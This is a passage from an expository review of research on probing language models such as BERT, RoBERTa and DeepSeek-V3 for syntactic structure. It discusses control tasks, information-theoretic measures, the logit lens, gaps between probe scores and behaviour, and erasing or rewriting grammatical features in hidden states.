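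Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control task. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its part-of-speech selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way of limiting probe complexity at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

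The structural probe is less open to this objection than an MLP, since it is linear and does much worse on an untrained network. But control tasks only measure how well a probe memorises facts about individual words. A probe could also learn a general shortcut, such as linking each verb to the nearest noun, which a control task wouldn't reveal.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reads a structure and one that learns it. They see probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between hidden states and a property. As with Harding's information test, a probe's loss gives a lower bound on that information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore argue that researchers should use the best probe they can build, however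 complex, because a weaker one would underestimate the information in the states.

This view has an awkward consequence. By the data-processing inequality, computing something from a sentence S can't add information about a property T:

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT's hidden states almost certainly carry exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the text itself. They can't carry more, because they are computed from the text. Two different sentences are also extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same states, so the words could in principle be recovered from the states. The same argument applies to an untrained network, as long as it also produces different states for different sentences.

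Pimentel and colleagues instead measured how much information BERT's states add to what the word alone provides. For part of speech, their estimates were higher for BERT than for the word-only control in just five of eleven languages. For dependency type, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Part of speech seems to be a poor test of whether a model has combined words into a structure, since the word alone is usually enough to identify it.

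In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. By that measure, an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the readable version, because the definition sets no limit on the work needed to decrypt it. A language model might contribute by making syntax easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues also saw the need for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

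Hewitt and colleagues use a measure of usable information that depends on a chosen family of probes, V:

I_V(h → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | h)

Here H_V(T | h) is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can achieve from the hidden states, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can achieve without them. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(T) − H_V(T | h) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, processing can increase the usable information by putting a property into a form that a linear probe can read. A trained network's hidden states can then contain more usable information about syntax than an untrained network's, or than the text.

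Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a different measure in 2020, called minimum description length. Suppose two people have the same hidden states, but only one of them has the labels. That person could send the labels to the other by describing a probe and correcting its mistakes. The fewer bits the whole message takes, the easier the property is to extract. A probe that had memorised thousands of random tags might be accurate, but describing it would take a long message. The measure penalises a probe for its complexity without setting a fixed limit. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers still have to choose a family of probes to search.

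Conditional probing uses the same idea to separate what a layer adds from what the word embeddings already contain. Researchers train one probe on the word's embedding e together with its hidden state h, and another on the embedding with zeros in place of the state. The layer's contribution is the difference in performance:

Perf([e; h]) − Perf([e; 0])

Subtracting the embedding's score from the hidden state's score can be misleading. Suppose a layer encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words like "rust", which can be a noun or a verb. It would score worse than the embeddings overall, even though it contained information they lack.

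This correction changed the results for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Conditional probing showed that only the part-of-speech information already present in the embeddings faded in later layers, while the information that depends on context lasted much longer. Ordinary comparisons had suggested that part-of-speech information faded as a whole. In ELMo, the correction halved the first layer's advantage over the second on coarse parts of speech, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

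### Nonsense words and small substitutions

A probe can also find the right links between words through their meaning. In "The dog chased the ball", someone who knew only that dogs chase and balls get chased could guess how the words connect. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for this with sentences that keep English grammar but use invented words, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They trained two kinds of probe on the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for normal sentences, then tested them on the nonsense ones. One was the structural probe, and the other was a perceptron probe, which also predicts distances but is trained directly to get the resulting tree right.

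Both probes did worse on the nonsense sentences with every model. The share of links that one probe recovered fell by 15.4 percentage points on average. The probes still beat the baselines in most cases, but by smaller margins, and BERT's lead shrank by 53% with one probe. A good part of the evidence for syntax in these models therefore depended on familiar words.

The rest of the lead may not have come from meaning. Invented words are unusual input, and the models may have failed to work out the structure of sentences that contained them. The probe's lower score would then correctly reflect worse hidden states. Diego-Simón and colleagues found in 2025 that a word's predictability in context had little effect on whether probes found its links, which suggests that surprise alone doesn't explain the drop. But the surprising words in that study were real words, whose typical uses a model can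 learn from text.

La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, made much smaller changes. They replaced a limited number of words in each sentence with synonyms of the same part of speech, such as "because" for "as", which should leave the syntax unchanged. They measured how far performance fell on four tasks: rebuilding the tree, tagging parts of speech, finding the root and estimating the tree's depth. They compared BERT and RoBERTa with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word the same vector in every sentence.

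All four were brittle. BERT was no more robust than the fixed vectors, and its deeper layers were no more robust than its shallow ones. A probe on fixed vectors can only respond to which words are present, so its brittleness must come from how it treats particular words. BERT was equally brittle, which suggests that probes trained on its states also depend heavily on particular words.

The test is severe, though, because it records the worst drop that the allowed substitutions can cause, and typical substitutions may do much less damage. A substitution can also change the tree even if it keeps the parts of speech the same. In "She ate the pasta with a fork", "with a fork" modifies "ate", but if "sauce" replaces "fork", the phrase modifies "pasta". Synonyms should rarely have this effect, so changed trees probably don't explain much of the result.

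Both tests show how far a probe's result carries over to other kinds of sentences. A human-like representation of syntax should carry over to both kinds, since people can tell the subject from the verb in a sentence of invented words and can still follow a sentence's structure when a synonym replaces a word.

### Where syntax and meaning are encoded

Most of this work concerns models from 2018 to 2023, but Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, they asked whether it represents syntax separately from meaning. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". They also gathered an English paraphrase of each original sentence and translations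 into six languages.

The researchers first measured how similar the model's hidden states were for matched sentences. If one original sentence is the nearest neighbour of another, their partners should also be close to each other. The resulting score is 0 for unrelated sets of sentences and 1 when the nearest neighbours always coincide. For matched sentences with the same parts of speech, the score was above 0.7 in every layer when the tokens' states were kept in order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and highest in the middle ones.

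Next they tried to isolate the two kinds of information. Averaging the states of many sentences with the same parts of speech should cancel their different meanings and leave what they share, a vector S. Averaging a sentence's translations should likewise leave mostly its meaning. To remove the syntactic part from a sentence's vector X, they subtracted its component along S:

X − ((X · S) / |S|²) S

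They then ran two probes on what was left. A linear probe identified the sequence of parts of speech, and a second test checked whether the correct paraphrase was among the three most similar sentences. The figures are for each test's best layer:

| What they removed | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's syntactic average | 10% | 90% |
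| Another sentence type's syntactic average | 81% | 85% |
| The average of its translations | 85% | 66% |
| The average of another sentence's translations | 85% | 83% |

The two kinds of information separate well on these tests, but less completely in the similarity scores. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same parts of speech, but removing syntax made paraphrases noticeably less similar, especially in the middle layers. So whether meaning is independent of syntax in DeepSeek-V3 depends partly on the measure.

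Acevedo and colleagues also treat syntax as only a sequence of part-of-speech categories. In their example, "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence as "I liked the twist in the plot", but the two sentences have different trees. They checked samples by hand and found that each sequence mostly corresponded to a single structure. But a model that encoded only the sequence, and no tree, could have produced the same results. The sentences were also short, with at most ten words.

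This helps explain why studies seem to disagree about which layers encode syntax. Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech have similar hidden states from DeepSeek-V3's first layers on, as one would expect if the words themselves largely determine that sequence. A syntax tree depends more on context, and linear probes recover it best from deeper layers. For BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral, the polar probe did best at layer 16, which is two-thirds of the way through BERT-large and halfway through the other two.

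### What a good score licenses

A successful probe shows that a property is available in a particular form. For example, Hewitt and Manning's result supports the claim that a linear map of BERT-large's middle layers recovers about four-fifths of the links in newspaper sentences, far more than the same kind of map recovers from an untrained network. The claim is relative to the class of probes (linear maps followed by squared distance), the kind of text and the way of drawing trees. Hewitt similarly argues in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe can show only whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a way the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

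Choosing a class of probes amounts to hypothesizing how the model encodes the property. A probe's success is more informative when the class is narrow, because fewer encodings would allow it. If even a moderately sized MLP can recover random labels, its success on real labels is weak evidence of how the model encodes them.

Whether a probe fails also depends on the kind of probe. When a linear probe wrongly links "cabinet" to "rust", BERT or Llama may still encode the correct link in a form that no linear map can recover. A more flexible probe might find it, but researchers would then have to show, with control tasks and new kinds of sentence, that the probe hadn't learned to compute the link itself.

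## When probes and model behaviour disagree

If models used the structure that probes recover, we would expect the models with the best probe scores to make the best grammatical choices too. Several studies have measured both on the same sentences, and the results often disagree, usually because the probe does better than the model. One explanation is that the model encodes the structure without using it to produce its output, so a model that fails a grammar test may still represent the grammar. Another is that the probe got its high score from something other than the structure, in which case the score isn't evidence that the model represents the grammar.

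### Probe scores and correct choices in 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probes with behaviour in 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3.1. They trained three syntax probes on newspaper sentences: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that can only rotate the hidden states and rescale their dimensions, and a "head word" probe that predicts which word each word depends on. They then ran the probes on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, the benchmark of English minimal pairs, and fitted a line across the 32 models:

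minimal-pair accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe accuracy

Across all of BLiMP, the structural probe accounted for about 5% of the variation between models (adjusted R² = 0.049, p = 0.117). The rotating variant accounted for 3.5% and the head word probe for none.

A model with better hidden states might do well on any probe, so Agarwal and colleagues also trained a probe on a task unrelated to syntax, predicting the distance between the fixed GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. When they trained it at the layers that suited the head word probe, its performance predicted overall BLiMP accuracy better than that of any syntax probe (adjusted R² = 0.117).

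Only one of the 13 phenomena in BLiMP, anaphor agreement ("The cats licked themselves", not "itself"), showed a significant relationship, and only with two of the three probes. The unrelated probe predicted accuracy on irregular forms about as well, so one success among 13 phenomena is weak evidence. For subject-verb agreement, the slope was slightly negative and far from significant.

With only 32 models, a relationship has to account for about an eighth of the variation to reach statistical significance, so the study could have missed a weak one. An overall probe score also averages over every link in a sentence, while a minimal pair may depend on only one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at single links in four difficult sets of pairs. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", for example, the relevant link joins "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets, for most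 models, the probe was right and the model wrong, or the reverse, on 40% to 60% of the pairs. If the two were unrelated and at least one of them was right half the time, they would disagree on 50%.

The 40% to 60% figure combines two kinds of disagreement. In some cases, the probe finds the link but the model gives the wrong verb a higher probability, as would happen if the model didn't use that information. In others, the model gives the right verb a higher probability but the probe misses the link. The probe may be wrong in these cases, since the sentence has the same form as "The keys to the cabinet rust", where Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes often link the verb to the wrong noun.

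Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether models succeeded more often on sentences that the probe parsed well. Only 26 of BLiMP's 67 sets had even one model with significantly higher probe scores on the pairs it got right, and only 8 had at least five such models.

A syntax probe's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of which grammatical choices a model will get right. But the models may still use syntax. A model might choose the verb form using something simpler than a tree, such as a feature that marks the subject as plural, and a probe trained to reconstruct whole trees could miss that feature.

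### Reading a middle layer through the output map

A probe has to learn from labelled examples, but researchers can also read a hidden state with machinery that the model already has. The output matrix W_U, which turns the final hidden state into vocabulary scores, also fits the state h at any earlier layer l, because the states at all layers have the same dimensions:

score of word c at layer l = (W_U h_l)_c

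The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 and called it the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts that, in GPT-2, the predictions it produces move fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. In the running example, researchers could compare the scores of "rust" and "rusts" at the word "cabinet" after every layer. If "rust" scored higher from layer 10 onwards, this would suggest that information favouring the plural had reached that position by that layer, in a form the output matrix can use.

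A low score is harder to interpret, because training fits the output matrix to the final layer only. Earlier layers may hold the same information in another form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the highest-scoring word was often the input word in more than half of the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also warns against trusting the logit lens in early layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small adjustment for each layer to match the model's final prediction. It needs no grammatical labels, but it reintroduces a trained component.

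A word's high score also doesn't show that the model uses it. As *PatchLens* (2026) points out, later layers may overwrite a word that scores highest at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears as a high-scoring word.

### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave?

In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) applied a behavioural test, the logit lens and a probe to the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Linguists call the understood subject of "leave" its controller. "Mary" is the nearest noun to "leave" in both sentences, so a rule that picks the nearest noun gives the right answer only for "told".

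The researchers wrote 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half of the "told" type and half of the "promised" type. They tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families. Each measurement was a choice between the two nouns:

- **Behaviour:** whether the model gives the right noun a higher probability after a question such as "Who is understood to leave early?", or prefers the right one of two paraphrases.
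- **Output map:** whether the logit lens gives the right noun a higher score, at whichever layer works best.
- **Probe:** whether a linear probe picks the right noun from the hidden states of the nouns and the second verb, at the best layer and with the best of five combinations of words.

In all seven models, average behaviour scored no higher than the output map, and the output map scored no higher than the probe. The gap was largest in the instruction-tuned version of the smallest Qwen3 model, which answered 6 of 24 questions about "promised" sentences correctly (0.250), while the probe scored 0.903.

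This ordering is partly a result of the study's design, because the output map and the probe were each scored at the best of many layers, while behaviour was not. If a hundred independent probes guessed at random on 24 sentences, the best would typically get about 18 right, a score of 0.75. Probes on neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation should be smaller, but it still matters with so few sentences.

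A more serious problem is that the main verb alone determines the answer. The answer is always the subject with "promised" and the object with "told", and all eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, "versprach". The hidden states at "Mary" and "leave" can carry information about the earlier verb, so a probe could score well by learning which answer goes with each verb.

Lu and colleagues tested for this by removing every sentence with a given verb from the probe's training data and then testing the probe on that verb. The table gives the probe's accuracy on "promised" sentences:

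| Model | New sentences, verbs may be familiar | New verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 0.903 | 0.472 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.625 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, base | 0.611 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 0.750 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.986 | 0.972 |

In the model with the largest gap, probe accuracy fell from 0.903 to about chance. In several others it fell well below chance, while accuracy on "told" sentences dropped by at most 0.11 in any model. Probes that assigned most unfamiliar verbs to the object would produce this pattern. So for the six smaller models, a high probe score is not evidence that the model encodes who is to leave, and Lu and colleagues accept that their interpretation is clear-cut only for the 14-billion-parameter model.

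That model also has a gap between probe and behaviour, but its size depends on how the researchers asked the question. On "promised" sentences, the model's behaviour scored 0.792 with questions and 0.583 with paraphrases. When the researchers presented the two candidates in both orders and averaged the results, it scored 0.938 in one format and 0.958 in another. Each of the 24 sentences is worth about 0.04, so both scores are within one sentence of the probe's 0.972. The only model whose probe works on new verbs therefore has almost no gap under the balanced test, while the largest gap is in a model whose probe fails on them.

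The nearest-noun explanation of the errors also seems doubtful. When the orders were balanced, the small instruction-tuned Qwen3 model's score rose from 0.250 to 0.500 or 0.646, depending on the format. Its base version scored higher on questions about "promised" sentences (0.708) than on questions about "told" sentences (0.375), the opposite of what a nearest-noun rule predicts.

### A probe for grammaticality

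Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, report a gap that generalises better to new material. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. For each of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using only the hidden state at the last token. They then tested the probe on linguist-built benchmarks, whose errors are mostly much subtler.

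They compared the probe's score with the probability the model gives the sentence, adjusted for length. One measure was the usual accuracy within minimal pairs. The other was the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, with 95% confidence intervals where they are wider than a single value:

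| Benchmark and comparison | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, within pairs | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLiMP, any two sentences | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA, any two sentences | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 |
| SyntaxGym, any two sentences | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |

On subject-verb agreement, the probe raised accuracy within pairs from 0.83 to 0.95. It didn't help on anaphor agreement, where probability was already right 99% of the time, or on ellipsis (sentences that leave out repeated words), where the probe did worse, at 0.74 against 0.82.

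The low scores for probability across unrelated sentences are expected because those sentences express different messages, so that part of the gap doesn't show that the model fails to use what it encodes. Prompting the model with a few examples and asking whether a sentence is grammatical gives a closer comparison. The probe also did better than prompting on every benchmark, although the smaller models may be poor at learning from examples in a prompt.

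The probe was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences ("The actor won the award") from implausible ones ("The actor won the battle"), which is evidence against it detecting general oddness rather than grammaticality. Its scores were also only weakly to moderately correlated with probability (0.09 to 0.47), which suggests that it wasn't just tracking probability.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested this more directly in 25 models. Their probe has very little room to learn anything by itself. It is a single direction, the difference between two averages:

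θ = (mean state of grammatical sentences) − (mean state of ungrammatical sentences)

To break the link between grammaticality and probability, they computed θ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy on other sentences fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. When they applied the probe at different words in the sentence, it detected nothing at the word before the error and began to work at the error itself.

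The probe also carried over between phenomena. When Li and Kim trained it on one BLiMP set and tested it on another, it beat a version with shuffled labels by a clear margin in 56% of cases on average. When they tested probes from BLiMP on differences in plausibility, truth and similar properties, the figure was 11%. So the direction mostly tracks grammaticality and, to a lesser extent, general acceptability.

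However, their probe didn't reliably beat probability. Within minimal pairs, it ranged from 13 points worse in small models to 7 points better in larger ones. Li and Kim probed only the final layer, while Wang and colleagues chose the best layer on their damaged sentences and trained a more flexible probe. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on how good the probe is.

Wang and colleagues also tried their English probe on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. Across unrelated sentences, it matched or beat probability in all six languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.83 in Swedish, against 0.66 for probability. But within Dutch minimal pairs, probability did better in all four models they tested. Probes trained on the other languages transferred less well. With Llama-3.2-1B, they scored 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.57 to 0.68 for the English probe, but they were trained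 on a different kind of data.

### Telling unused information from an artefact

Changing the hidden state and watching the output can't decide between the two explanations if the result is null. Lu and colleagues shifted the hidden states of the small instruction-tuned Qwen3 model along the direction their probe had found, but none of the model's 18 wrong answers about "promised" sentences became right, however large the shift. We would expect this if the model encoded the controller without using it, and also if the probe had only learned particular verbs.

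The probe may also have found a direction that barely affects the model's output when others would have changed it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary linear probes find directions that predict a concept but have little effect on the output. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect made the model much easier to steer, and the probes still detected the concept about as well.

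A more informative test uses sentences for which the two explanations make different predictions. A probe that has learned a list of verbs should fail on new ones, and Lu and colleagues found this failure in six models. The probe for their 14-billion-parameter model passed, but it might still respond to a class of promise-like verbs. Sentences with the same verb and different controllers would test this. In "John asked Mary to leave", Mary is the one who would leave, but in "John asked Mary to be allowed to leave", John is. A probe that only tracks the verb would give the same answer for both.

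Passing such a test would show that the information is in the hidden states. To show that the model merely fails to use it when answering questions, researchers could look for another output that depends on it. For example, in "John promised Mary to behave…", the controller determines whether the next word should be "himself" or "herself". If shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction changed the model's choice of pronoun while its answers to questions stayed wrong, the model would be using the information for one task but not the other. If such shifts never changed any output, the information would still be recoverable, but on Harding's and Yetman's accounts the hidden states would not represent the controller.

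## Erasing or rewriting a grammatical feature

Researchers can test whether a model uses a grammatical feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, by erasing or rewriting it in a hidden state. Erasing removes the information, while rewriting changes it, for example by making the hidden state represent a plural subject as singular. Rewriting allows a more specific test than checking whether the output gets worse, because researchers can use grammar to predict which wrong answer the model should give. Harding's "ablate" and "correct" interventions are stricter versions of erasing and rewriting.

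The studies in this section were published between 2020 and 2024 and all examined versions of BERT, so they don't show how current models work. Most gave BERT a sentence with one word blanked out, then changed its hidden states at the blank, at the subject or throughout the sentence.

### Erasure by repeated projection

The best-known way to erase a feature is iterative null-space projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and others introduced in 2020. It begins with a linear probe for grammatical number, which in effect measures how far each hidden state h lies along a direction w. The method then subtracts from every state its component along w, as Acevedo and colleagues did with their syntactic averages:

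h′ = h − ((w · h) / |w|²) w

The product w · h′ is now zero for every word, so this probe can no longer distinguish them. The vectors whose product with w is zero form the probe's null space.

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with "keys" at (3, 1), "key" at (−1, −3) and a probe direction w of (1, 1). For "keys", w · h is 4 and |w|² is 2, so the method subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). For "key", w · h is −4, so the method adds 2 × (1, 1) and also leaves (1, −1), which makes the two forms identical. "Dogs" at (4, 0) and "dog" at (0, −4) both end up at (2, −2), so "dog" and "key" still have different states.

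With actual states, a new probe can usually still predict number after one projection. Researchers therefore train a second probe, project out its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. Each round also removes any other information along that direction. In the example, a second round would move every word to (0, 0), making "key" indistinguishable from "dog". Because all the probes are linear, information about number that is encoded non-linearly may survive.

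### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to erase six properties, one at a time, from BERT's final hidden states. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Removing any direction might make predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the first version of the experiment, the input included the word itself, and BERT was right about 94% of the time before they erased anything.

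| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
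| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how much a property matters for the task. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the accuracy BERT lost when a property was removed is about −0.09 (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence by itself, because with only six properties even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't have been statistically significant. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, since a probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet BERT predicted words no worse without that information.

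Accuracy always fell more for properties that required removing more directions, so Elazar and colleagues don't rank the properties by importance. For dependency types, removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the targeted ones. When the researchers blanked out the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal. This experiment therefore gives little support to the paper's claim that BERT uses dependency types to predict words.

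The evidence on parts of speech is much stronger, partly because the errors were the kind one would expect. When BERT had to predict a blanked-out word, erasing coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy on determiners fell from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the erasure, BERT often put a noun or verb where a grammatical word belonged, for example "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it made this kind of error 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

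Erasing a property from the final layer can't show whether earlier layers used it. When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, with the word blanked out, the model's predictions got somewhat worse. Later layers can also recover information erased from earlier ones. When the researchers erased coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

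### Following a subject's number through BERT

Word prediction draws on many kinds of information, so it is hard to say in advance how erasing one kind should affect it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that no model can do without grammatical number: picking the verb form in the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. They erased number from BERT's hidden state at either the subject or the blanked-out verb.

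Erasing information about number at the subject harmed agreement only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb's position harmed agreement only after layer 9. The information must therefore move from the subject to the verb's position in roughly the first eight layers. To trace its route, Lasri and colleagues blocked some of the attention between words. Accuracy fell by about 10% when the verb's position couldn't attend to the subject directly, and by up to 40% when no word could, so much of the information evidently passes through other words.

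They also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing verb-derived directions at the subject did not damage agreement, and neither did erasing noun-derived directions at the blanked-out verb. This also helps check the method, because if erasure damaged agreement simply by removing part of the state, these erasures should have damaged it too.

### Making BERT choose the wrong verb

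Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the subject's number instead of erasing it. A single change to the formula makes this possible:

h′ = h − α ((w · h) / |w|²) w

Setting α to 1 erases the feature, as described above. Setting it to 2 moves the state equally far to the other side, so in the two-dimensional example "keys" moves from (3, 1) to (−1, −3), where "key" was. Hao and Linzen applied the formula along up to eight directions, which they found by repeated projection.

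They tested BERT on sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire … happy", where it had to choose between "is" and "are". Accuracy should fall to about 50% if the edit merely destroyed the information about grammatical number, but towards zero if it swapped singular and plural. When they edited the states of all the words at layer 8, with α at 5, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 15.4%. General damage would be very unlikely to make BERT choose the wrong form so consistently.

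The edit was also specific. Changing the states of words other than nouns and verbs along the same eight directions did not affect how well BERT predicted those words. Making the change along eight random directions instead multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by about 53. The main result also held for 25 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained from different random starting points.

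Changing only the subject's state at layer 8 had a much weaker effect, leaving accuracy at 57.5%. This was because of sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that "author" is singular. In those sentences, changing the subject's state did nothing, even when the state of "admires" was changed too. Where the subject was the only clue to its number, reversing its state in any layer up to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In the top layers, the edit worked only with directions learned at the verb's position, consistent with Lasri and colleagues' findings. At layer 12, such an edit left accuracy at 7.6%.

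These results show that BERT uses a linear encoding of number to choose the verb. They don't show whether the encoding is tied to the subject or to the first noun, because in sentences of this form the two are the same word.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

One rewriting experiment targeted a feature closer to sentence structure. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "skater" because it lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used a method they called AlterRep to change whether BERT's state at the blanked-out verb marked it as inside or outside the clause.

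They first trained linear probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using repeated projection to find eight directions. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, so the probes couldn't rely on agreement. For comparison, they included sentences with nearly the same words but no relative clause, such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". They then edited the state at the blank so that all the probes would classify it as inside the clause, or all would classify it as outside.

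If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, marking the verb as inside the clause should make BERT more likely to choose a verb form that agrees with "officers". In BERT-base, the average probability of an error was 8% before the edits, and this edit raised it by up to 14 percentage points. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, although the low starting probability left little room for improvement. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the opposite edit lowered it by as much as 16 points, but this result is harder to interpret because any disturbance that made BERT less certain could help on sentences chosen for its mistakes.

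Neither edit had a significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and random directions didn't reproduce the pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other four, but less strongly, so BERT seems to encode relative clauses in a way that is partly shared between types. Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers.

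A model that always matched the verb to the first noun should not change its verb when the clause boundary moves. AlterRep's results are therefore evidence against the possibility that BERT relies on that rule alone, which Hao and Linzen's design can't exclude. But the effect was modest. Even after the most damaging edit, BERT on average still gave the correct form most of the probability, so other information must also have influenced its choice.

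### Two readings of the same words

The missing word in "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling" could be "were", if she saw both of them falling, or "was", if "the dog" begins a new clause. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited BERT's hidden states towards one parse or the other. They used Hewitt and Manning's structural probes for distance and depth, and added non-linear versions with two or three layers.

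Starting from the original states z, they repeatedly made a small change of the form

z ← z − η ∇L(f(z), s)

Here f(z) is the tree structure the probe predicts, s is the target structure, L measures the difference between the two, and η sets the size of each step. Tucker and colleagues kept the probe fixed while changing the hidden states, and called the results counterfactual embeddings. Both trees are valid for these words, so an edit need not produce an ungrammatical reading.

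With a three-layer distance probe, edits towards the plural reading of 243 such sentences made plural words more probable than edits towards the singular reading did. This held in layers 4 to 21 of BERT-large's 24. The method also worked on sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet … ran", where edits towards one parse tree favoured words like "she" and edits towards the other favoured adverbs like "immediately". General damage can't easily explain these results, because the two edits moved the predictions in different directions.

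Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe predicted depth well. Edits with any of the probes also failed to consistently change the answers of a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. For example, in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?", the answer should depend on whether "with the telescope" modifies "saw" or "the boy". The researchers suggested that this version might not use the syntax their probes detected, but said they couldn't prove it.

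### Redundant copies

A year later, much of that negative result turned out to come from the probes. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a hidden state might contain the same information twice. If the probe reads one copy and the model's later layers use the other, an edit based on the probe changes the wrong copy, so the output stays the same.

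They tested for redundancy by cutting BERT's hidden states in half. If the halves Z₁ and Z₂ carry some of the same information about a word's depth D in the tree, then

I(Z; D) < I(Z₁; D) + I(Z₂; D)

In the question-answering model, each half of the state carried almost as much information as the whole. The estimates were 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information, like bits) for the halves and 2.8 for the whole.

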